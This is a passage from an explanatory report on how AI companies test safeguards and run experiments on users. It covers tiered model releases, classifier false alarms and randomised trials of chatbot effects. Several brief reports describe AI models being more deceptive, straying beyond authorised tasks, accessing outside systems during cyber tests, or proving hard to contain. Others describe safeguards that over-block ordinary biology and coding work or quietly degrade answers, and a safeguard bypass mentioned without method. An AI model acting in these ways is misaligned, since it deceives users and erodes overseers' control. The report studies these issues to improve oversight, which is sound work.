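On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a single model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with every safeguard on. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check conversations for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When they detect either, the user gets a notice and an answer from an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, in what Anthropic calls a fallback.

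Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic gave it to a small group of companies that defend software and infrastructure. Anthropic also planned a version for vetted biology researchers that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber safeguards.

| | Biology safeguards on | Biology safeguards lifted |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyber safeguards on** | Fable 5, for everyone | Planned, for vetted biology researchers |
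| **Cyber safeguards lifted** | Mythos 5, for vetted cyber defenders | No programme |

This is three-quarters of a two-by-two design, like the four-arm trial of the chat assistant. With three cells, a researcher could estimate the fourth by assuming that the effects of lifting each safeguard simply add up:

harm with both lifted = harm with cyber lifted + harm with biology lifted − harm with neither lifted

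The assumption fails if someone with both kinds of help could do something that neither kind allows alone. This could be detected only by testing the fourth cell, in which people have both kinds of help, and that is the most dangerous cell to test.

The tiers also lack the random assignment that companies use in product tests. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to people it had reason to trust. Suppose one in 10,000 members of the public would try to use the model for a cyberattack, and the safeguards stop 90% of those attempts, so one in 100,000 succeeds. Suppose also that only one in a million vetted defenders would try, and nothing stops them. Successful misuse would then be ten times rarer in the tier without cyber safeguards, because its users are much less likely to attempt an attack.

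With 10,000 vetted defenders, the chance of seeing no misuse would be 99%. Anthropic could not tell from such a record whether its vetting had kept attackers out, the model was of little use to them, or the group was too small. The first explanation is a reason to keep vetting people, while the second is a reason to relax the safeguards for everyone.

Counting suspicious requests instead of attacks creates the opposite problem. A defender looking for weaknesses in her own company's software may ask the same questions as an attacker. Mythos 5 could therefore receive many more suspicious requests than Fable 5 even if nobody misuses it.

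The company with the chat assistant would have the same difficulty if it lifted its medical restrictions for verified doctors. Hardly any doctors would stop taking their own medicine on a chatbot's advice, but this would reveal very little about what the public would do.

### Same model, same tasks

Researchers can rule out the effect of different users by giving both versions the same tasks. Any difference in results beyond chance must then come from the safeguards.

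Before the launch, Anthropic tested how much dangerous help its classifiers remove. When the classifiers could block requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of cyberattack tests. These tests included no attempts to evade the safeguards, so the result applies only to direct requests. To assess the risk from more determined attackers, Anthropic relied on people trying to defeat the safeguards. An outside competition ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a method that worked universally, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

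The same approach can measure how much the safeguards hinder legitimate users. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives results for both versions of the September model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the 5.1-point gap to cyber safeguards that interrupted tasks unrelated to hacking.

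Chance may account for some of the gap. On a related test of scientific tasks, Anthropic put the standard error at 3.5 to 4.5 points per model. The gap also depends on how often the safeguards reroute tasks and how much worse the fallback model does on them. Rerouting 10% of tasks would lower the overall success rate by 5.1 points if success on those tasks fell by 51 points. Rerouting 25% would have the same effect if success on them fell by about 20 points. Anthropic can therefore narrow the gap by improving the fallback model as well as the classifiers. By August it was sending biology requests to the newer Opus 5.

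A benchmark does not contain the same mix of work as real use. Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but this average hides large differences between groups of users. Suppose biologists account for three of every 100 sessions, and a fallback interrupts all three along with one of the other 97. The overall rate is 4%, but the model is nearly useless to biologists. This is plausible because Anthropic has said it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

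The rate of false alarms can also fall without any improvement in the classifiers if the users who trigger the most false alarms get annoyed and leave. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because its safeguards interrupted them.

Outsiders can count only the interruptions they can see. At launch, Fable 5 had another safeguard that, without notifying users, made it worse at helping them build advanced AI. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Behold Mythos!* describes the angry response from developers and researchers, after which Anthropic made the safeguard visible. Until then, a researcher who got a poor answer from Fable 5 could not have known whether the model was bad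 at the task or the safeguard had weakened the answer.

Even a perfect count of false alarms would not show how much benefit people lost, because the fallback model may have answered well enough. Anthropic could have both models answer a sample of harmless requests that its classifiers had blocked, then ask experts which answers were more useful. This would help estimate the benefit lost to false alarms without changing anyone's access.

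### Nineteen days in June

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The question was whether the researchers had unlocked the abilities that made the model dangerous or had only got it to do something other models would do anyway. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, including some from competitors, and many produced the same results. This is good evidence for the second explanation, because weaker models should have failed if the tasks required Fable 5's special abilities.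 However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an interest in this result, because it was trying to get its product back.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, but objects to recalling a model over one narrow finding. It argues that applying that standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases of the most advanced models.

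Researchers can sometimes learn from a sudden interruption like this by comparing users who lost access with users who kept it. The government's order as written would have allowed such a comparison, between Americans and foreigners, although the two groups differ in many ways. But Anthropic cut off everyone, which left no comparison group. Fable 5 had also been available for just three days, too short to establish a normal rate of misuse, and anyone who lost it could switch to another model.

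On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations, but Fortune (2026) reported that the letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, an outcome that *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described as a fragile truce. So for a few days only Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was available. This makes sense if careful vetting protects against misuse better than classifiers do, but nobody had tested that.

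### Tiers that keep changing

Fable 5 returned with an extra classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but interrupted harmless coding more often. Anthropic then loosened the safeguards in several steps. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains the August change, and *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the figure for November.

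| Date (2026) | Change to the public version | Effect Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Extra cyber classifier | More false alarms in routine coding |
| 7 August | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Version 5.1, which may look for software vulnerabilities | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code |
| 9 November | Version 5.2 | 55% less likely to block a safe prompt by mistake |

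These percentages measure different things, so multiplying them would not give the total improvement. Part of the September drop also came from a more accurate classifier, and part came from Anthropic deciding that looking for vulnerabilities was now acceptable.

None of the figures measures how much more harm got through. Anthropic says it checked that the new biology classifier still generally caught dangerous requests. For a fuller comparison, it could run the old and new classifiers on the same requests, let only one decide what to block, and have experts examine the requests that the two classified differently. It could do this during a week when nothing else changed and without giving any user a different product, but it would not learn what people would have done with the answers.

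Comparing one version with the next is harder because Anthropic changes so much at once. Version 5.1 brought a new model, new safeguards, lower costs and new privacy terms on the same day. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company also chose a wider safety margin for its cyber classifiers because the model had become better at hacking. If misuse stayed level from one version to the next, the effects of the stronger model and the wider margin might have cancelled out. American duck managers created a similar problem by allowing more hunting when ducks were plentiful.

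The vetted tiers changed too. By September Anthropic had enrolled its first life scientists in a programme for Mythos 5.1. This filled the third cell of the table, except that the model had safeguards designed for professional research instead of none. Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations at the time. In November Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it had expanded its biology and cybersecurity programmes.

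### Learning from people who apply

OpenAI vets people as well. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. Comparing the two companies' programmes would reveal little about vetting, because the companies have different models and partners.

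Comparing applicants within the same programme would be better, because they have more in common with each other than with the general public. If a company admits applicants in batches, it could check whether those admitted early fix more security flaws during the wait than those still waiting. The comparison would be unfair if the company let in the biggest or most capable organisations first.

The company could also score applicants and admit everyone above a cutoff. If the cutoff is 70, an applicant with 69 should be much like one with 71, so a sudden jump in results at 70 is probably due to access. Economists call this a regression discontinuity. It estimates the effect of access only for applicants near the cutoff, and it needs a lot of them. Either method could show how much the model helps defenders. Neither would be much use for measuring misuse, because almost nobody near the cutoff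 is likely to be a criminal.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried a safeguard that applies equally to all users. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

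This comparison bears on a disagreement about where models' hacking ability comes from. If they learned it mainly from descriptions of attacks, removing those descriptions should have erased most of the filtered version's gain over its predecessor. It kept about five-sixths of that gain, which suggests that general programming skill matters more. However, the filter may have missed some descriptions. A score of 90.5% is also close to the maximum, so the test may understate how much such descriptions help on harder tasks.

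Moonshot made the model available for download on 4 November, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Filtering the training data affects every copy of a model, including downloaded copies that a classifier on a company's servers does not protect. But Moonshot cannot see how people use their copies, so it cannot tell from usage whether the lower score led to fewer attacks.

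### The first stage is inside the lab

Employees usually get a new model before anyone else, and some models are never released more widely. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

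A researcher who studies only released models would include GPT-6.2 but miss GPT-6.1, and so would underestimate how often training produces a model that fails. The failed model may also be more useful for finding causes. If OpenAI changed a few things between the two, retesting GPT-6.1 with each change made separately could show which one mattered, but an outsider cannot run those tests.

Keeping a model inside the company while studying it largely protects against misuse, since employees are easier to vet and watch than the public. It protects less against misalignment, where the model itself acts against its developers' wishes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that, for several kinds of misalignment, a catastrophe is less likely to arise from customers' use than from use inside the company. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber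 Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed outside systems during internal cyber tests. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of one kind of training while it strengthened its safeguards.

A company that gives access to a model first to staff, then to trusted partners and then to the public faces a rising risk of misuse, but it may have faced the most serious risk of misalignment at the start. Problems that appear at the first stage could already do serious harm, and a public release without incidents would not show that the internal stage had been safe.

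Some models may never move beyond internal use. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models internal. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

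An internal-only model would have no outside users to report problems and no public record of incidents. Companies' published rules do not fully make up for this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its process for assessing severe risks to models deployed outside the company, and to internal ones only "in some cases". Outside evaluators sometimes get access to internal information. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, used internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated how much faster the company's models were improving. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

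## Randomised trials with consenting participants

A company's server records rarely show what happens to users after they close the app. To learn whether a chatbot makes people lonelier or helps a beginner do laboratory work, researchers have recruited volunteers, randomly assigned them to different AI conditions and measured the results directly.

### A month of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes one of these trials, run jointly by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to type, speak to a neutral, professional voice, or speak to a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned the type of conversation. A third of participants could discuss anything, a third got a personal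 question each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and a third got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. Combining the three modes with the three conversation types made nine groups of about 109 people.

Participants answered questionnaires about four outcomes: loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life). The table shows regression coefficients for the differences in scores after four weeks, adjusted for starting scores, age, gender and daily time with the chatbot. Negative coefficients are better.

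| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal instead of open-ended conversation | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

These effects are small, the largest being −0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. But most people had little dependence to lose, since the average score was 1.45 at the first measurement. That measurement came after a week of use, so the trial could have missed an effect that appeared in the first few days.

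On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialized slightly less. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they could not tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. They mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

The comparison between voice and text has a subtler weakness because it adjusts for time spent using the chatbot. People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.6 and text for 4.4. Someone who types for six minutes a day is an unusually keen user of text, while six minutes is ordinary for the engaging voice. If keen users tend to become more dependent anyway, comparing people with equal usage makes voice look better than it is. Comparing the randomly assigned groups without this adjustment would avoid the problem.

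### Does heavy use cause dependence?

Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, though individual averages ranged from one minute to almost 28. Those who spent more time with it were lonelier and more dependent at the end of the month, had more problematic use and socialized less. Time spent was most strongly associated with dependence. The apparent advantages of voice faded with heavy use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialized less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text.

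Heavy use may cause dependence, or people who are becoming dependent may use the chatbot more. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations because Fang and colleagues set a minimum of five minutes and let participants choose how much longer to spend. Adjusting for starting scores helps account for people who were already lonely or dependent, but not for someone whose partner leaves in the second week and who then feels lonelier and talks to the chatbot more.

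The right safeguard also depends on which explanation is correct. A daily time limit should reduce dependence if heavy use causes it, but if dependence causes heavy use, the limit might only take away something people find comforting. To find out which causes the other, researchers would have to randomly assign how much people use the chatbot.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run between May and July 2026 with 625 American ChatGPT users. The researchers asked them to stop using AI assistants, randomly assigning about half to stop for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers checked for ChatGPT messages sent from other devices. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and the difference was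 0.16 two weeks after the break ended. The 14-day group also saw more people in person, but the break had no significant effect on mood or general well-being.

Because the trial randomised how long people stopped using AI, this is better evidence that using AI can make people lonelier. But the effect was only a third of the size the researchers had designed the trial to detect. Also, 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, and the people who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed.

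The trial also gives little support to the idea that each extra minute of use does harm. If each minute did, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping, but Zhao and colleagues found no relationship between daily use and the benefit. People with older accounts did benefit more. The researchers recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably left out those most attached to it, so the question about emotional dependence remains open.

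Other trials have randomly varied the chatbot's behaviour. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They separately randomised whether the model could draw on earlier conversations and whether people discussed personal matters or politics.

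The warmer versions increased attachment. For example, people were about six points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended. But warmth had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. Discussing personal matters left people with slightly worse emotional health than discussing politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

Memory had no discernible effect on health and little effect on most other outcomes, although participants clearly noticed it. This is evidence against the memory hypothesis in the chat assistant example, but only mild evidence, because Kirk and colleagues were not studying medical advice and a doubt about a drug might take longer than four weeks to become firm.

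Their results also show how a short A/B test can mislead. In the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points, but people's sadness at saying goodbye had grown. A one-day test would have measured the warmer versions at their most appealing and missed the growing attachment.

Sycophancy may cause similar hidden harm. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. After three weeks with a sycophantic AI, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. When they could choose between response styles, most people still preferred the sycophantic one because it made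 them feel most understood. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o could detect that kind of preference, but the company did not report measuring satisfaction with friends and family.

Some trials have found no overall harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and a month later the word games were more habit-forming. A trial this small could easily miss an effect the size of the one Zhao and colleagues found.

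### Beginners in a laboratory

Researchers can also study a risk of misuse with volunteers who intend no harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that could easily be chance, but the AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

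The trial bears on a dispute about what stops novices from doing dangerous biology. A good AI model should help them a lot if they mainly lack information, but much less if they mainly lack practical skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% on computer-based biology tasks, which require no laboratory skill. Together, the two results seemed to favour the practical-skill hypothesis.

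But the laboratory trial is weak evidence because so few people finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. A non-significant result was therefore about 95% likely if AI made no difference and 64% likely if it doubled the odds, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should have raised their probability of no effect only from 50% to 60%. The result is stronger evidence against a tripling, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting.

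A later reanalysis complicates the practical-skill explanation. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) checked participants' notebooks and conversations for one planning step that required no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right, of whom 12 later succeeded at the task. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41%, instead of 21%.

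The AI models often gave wrong advice, so a third hypothesis is that novices needed information and the AI failed to provide it reliably. The reanalysis cannot show how many of the other novices would have succeeded with a correct plan, since they might have failed at the practical work anyway. Testing that would require a trial on harmless tasks that randomly varied both the quality of the advice and the amount of practical training.

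Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes. The laboratory result is therefore out of date as an estimate of what current AI can do, although nobody appears to have published a full repeat with newer models. It is still a useful baseline for how novices perform with the internet alone. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to finish.

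A repeat trial could considerably change people's estimates of the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that if a future trial found AI multiplied novices' success by five, they would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 157 people attempted practice cyberattack challenges, half of them with AI. AI generally had no statistically significant effect on whether people completed a whole attack. On the easiest challenge, it raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among people with technical experience. But the models refused some requests from half of the people who used them. The small overall effect could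 therefore mean that the models were not very useful or that their safeguards worked. Distinguishing between these explanations would require another group using the same models without safeguards.

### What volunteers cannot replace

In all these trials, the researchers measured outcomes that a company's usage data would not normally contain, such as loneliness or success in a laboratory. The trials of biology, hacking and giving up AI also compared people who had AI with people who did not. A company's A/B test usually gives everyone some version of the product. The company could hardly lock half its customers out for two weeks without asking them, but researchers can do this with participants who have agreed, subject to the rules on consent.

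Volunteers are not a random sample of users, and there are never very many of them. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI and MIT paired their trial with a study of live use. Automated analysis of more than 3 million conversations showed that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the strongest emotional signals. A trial may include hardly any such people. If one user in 1,000 is in serious trouble, there is a 90% chance that a group of 109 contains none.

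The trials of biology and hacking also do not show what a determined criminal could do, who might keep trying for a year, recruit a skilled accomplice or use tools built after the trial. The effects of chatbots on relationships may take years to develop, but the trials of chatbot use described here followed people for at most about seven weeks.

Even eight weeks is a long time for an AI company. According to METR (2026), the biology trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year, and companies launched four leading models while it ran. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release. It says this makes sense only if companies can still tighten their safeguards after a release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable.

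The company with the chat assistant could combine the two methods by inviting users to join a study before assigning them to its four arms. Those who agreed would answer regular questions about whether they were still taking their medicine. Suppose 1% of participants without the memory feature stop taking their medicine in a month, and 2% of those with it do. The company would need about 2,300 people with memory and 2,300 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If both rates were a hundred times lower, it would need about 235,000 in each group. It could find that many people in its live traffic, but it would then have to guess from their conversations who had stopped.

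## Ethical and legal limits on experimenting with safeguards

Companies usually test changes to a live product without asking users, whereas volunteers in a trial have agreed to take part. Some users object when they find out, as developers did over Anthropic's test of Claude Code's plans. Psychologists disagree about whether people dislike the experiment itself or one of the versions being tested. If people dislike a version, a company can avoid most objections by choosing the versions more carefully.

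### What people object to

In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) report 16 studies in which 5,873 people rated how appropriate various decisions were, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5. In the first study, a hospital director wants to remind doctors of safety steps that prevent deadly infections. Participants who read that the director would print the steps on every doctor's badge rated this 3.93 on average, and those who read that the director would put up a poster in every treatment room rated it 4.35. The average was only 2.74 among those who read that the director would randomly assign patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster.

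Meyer and colleagues then tested seven topics outside hospitals. The last column of the table, calculated from the two policy columns, shows how many people would object to at least one policy if objections to the two were statistically independent.

| Topic | Objected to policy A | Objected to policy B | Objected to the experiment | Would object to A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 21.2% | 22.9% |
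| Self-driving cars | 11.5% | 19.0% | 28.0% | 28.3% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 16.7% | 18.4% |
| Relieving poverty | 24.0% | 10.7% | 35.0% | 32.1% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 31.7% | 36.5% |
| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 21.9% | 35.6% |

In every row, more people objected to the experiment than to either policy, but in five of the seven rows the figure in the last column is even higher. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, explain why this matters with the example of a host who randomly serves guests a dessert with either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of guests cannot eat dairy and a different 30% cannot eat peanuts, 60% will object to the random assignment, even though none of them objects to experiments in general.

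Each person's rating of the experiment should be compared with the same person's rating of the policy they like least. Because each participant had rated only one option, Dietvorst and colleagues paired ratings from different people, using new data to estimate how closely one person's two ratings would agree. In this comparison, the experiments averaged 3.48 and the least-liked policies 3.44, so the aversion to experiments disappeared.

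*Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2020) reports six studies in which people judged changes to company policy or experiments testing those changes. When people accepted every policy in an experiment, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and a lack of consent. When they found one of the policies unacceptable, they also found the experiment unacceptable, but less so than the policy itself.

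The worst-policy explanation works less well in medicine. In another study by Meyer and colleagues, a doctor gives all his patients one approved blood pressure drug, gives them all another, or assigns the two at random. Participants had no information favoring either drug, yet they rated random assignment much lower. Dietvorst and colleagues reply that only the experimenting doctor seems unsure how to treat his patients, and that he may be breaking the law.

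Meyer and colleagues had partly tested whether people dislike leaving treatment to chance. They changed the scenario so that patients at a walk-in clinic saw whichever doctor was free, so every patient's drug depended on luck. The gap shrank by about 30%, and in a second group of participants it was small enough to be explained by random variation.

In a follow-up whose abstract appears in *Is randomization repugnant?*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) avoided the dessert problem by having the same people judge both policies and the experiment. People often disapproved of an experiment even though they approved of both policies. So the two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Dislike of the worst policy seems to explain most objections to ordinary business experiments, but some people also dislike experiments themselves, especially medical ones. The chat assistant's trial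 involves both a business and people's medicine, so the company should expect some complaints even if every arm is acceptable.

### Two experiments that caused a backlash

For a week in January 2012, Facebook left some emotional posts out of the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether emotions spread between friends. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. Facebook did not ask the users for permission because it relied on their acceptance of its general data policy.

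Kramer, who worked at Facebook, apologised for how the paper described the research and for the anxiety it had caused, and said the research's benefits might not have justified that anxiety. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, apologised for poor communication. The company later said it should have considered other methods and introduced extra review for sensitive research. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, said its ethics board had not needed to review the study because its researchers had seen only the results. The journal did not retract the paper but published an expression of concern that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. It also noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US rules for research on people.

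Researchers at the University of Zurich spent four months posting AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with their opinions. They posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder, and did not tell users that AI had written them. They randomly assigned each post to receive one of three kinds of reply. The first was based only on the post itself. The second also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI model had guessed from earlier posts. The third came from a model trained on comments that had already changed people's minds.

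The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules but argued that AI persuasion was important enough to justify it. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, they falsely told the AI that the users had given informed consent. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong.

The university's spokeswoman confirmed to Ho (2025) that an ethics committee had reviewed the project. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval but had warned the lead researcher. The committee had recommended changes, but its decisions were not legally binding, a spokesperson told 404 Media for *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers decided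 not to publish. The university promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before future studies, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

Both cases fit the worst-arm explanation fairly well. Many people would object to a company hiding cheerful posts to see whether users became gloomier, or to a university secretly sending AI models to argue with them, even if everyone were treated the same way. But people also objected to the lack of consent.

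### What consent can and cannot do

Consent lets people weigh a risk against circumstances that only they know. A user who takes heart medicine may want to avoid a trial arm that someone in good health would join. Agreeing to a company's general terms does not give her that choice, because the terms do not describe the trial.

People are inconsistent about when they want to be asked. Across the four experiments for which Meyer and colleagues analysed written comments, 18% of those who read about an A/B test complained about a lack of consent or notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy imposed on everyone made the same complaint, although nobody had asked the people affected in that case either. This inconsistency could be as much a reason to ask people more often about ordinary changes as a reason to dismiss the complaint about experiments.

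*An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests matching the method to the risk. Comparing two versions of a message is usually harmless. When the topic is sensitive or manipulation is possible, researchers may do better to use a website they control, where they can ask for consent or, if asking would spoil the experiment, explain it to participants afterwards. The company with the chat assistant could ask for consent without affecting the experiment much, by telling users that it is comparing versions with and without memory, that some versions may give worse medical advice, and that they can leave at any time.

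van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, argues that individual consent does not work for technologies whose risks fall on whole communities. It may be impossible to identify everyone whom a chemical plant could harm, and asking them all would give each person a veto, however large the benefits. With a new technology, even the developer may not know enough about the risks to inform people properly.

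He replaces individual consent with 16 conditions, which he derives from the four main principles of medical ethics:

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Try other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor risks while protecting privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid becoming locked in; do not undermine resilience |
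| Do good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
| Respect autonomy | Inform people; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let people influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Be fair | Exclude vulnerable people, protect them further or make sure they particularly benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; reverse harm or compensate for it |

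A staged rollout already satisfies some of these conditions, since it scales up gradually and the company can usually stop it. The first condition is a good reason to replay old conversations before trying a change on anyone. Democratic approval is much harder to get, because a company's managers are not a democratically legitimate body and few legislatures will want to vote on a memory feature.

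Van de Poel wrote mainly about technologies that spread through society without anyone in charge of the experiment. He expects people to learn from them by trial and error rather than by testing hypotheses, so he loosens some of the rules for medical experiments. Those rules become relevant again when a company randomly assigns users to experimental groups, because the company is clearly in charge of an experiment. One rule is to use sound methods. Another, from the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code for medical research, is to test a new treatment against the best proven one.

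### When experts disagree about which arm is better

Doctors have a similar problem when they enrol patients in a trial, because a doctor who thinks one treatment is better should presumably prescribe it. In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987), the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman argued that it is enough for informed experts to disagree honestly about which treatment is better, a state called clinical equipoise, even if each has a favourite. If the doctor's own opinion had to be perfectly balanced, one encouraging result or even a hunch would end the trial. Freedman also wanted researchers to design the trial so that its result could be expected to settle the disagreement.

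By this standard, the chat company could run its trial even if it was 70% sure memory was the cause, as long as other informed people disagreed about whether users were better off with memory. Freedman's second requirement rules out a trial too small to change anyone's mind, since such a trial would put people at risk for nothing.

Equipoise is uncertainty about which arm is better for people, which is different from the uncertainty about explanations that the weights on rival hypotheses represent. Engineers may disagree completely about why a model gives dangerous advice and still agree that users would be safer without that model. Keeping some users on it might be very informative but would fail Freedman's test.

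His test was also designed for treatments that mainly affect the patient. With a safeguard against misuse, users in the less protected arm may be better off because the model refuses fewer of their requests, while other people bear the risk.

### People who never joined the trial

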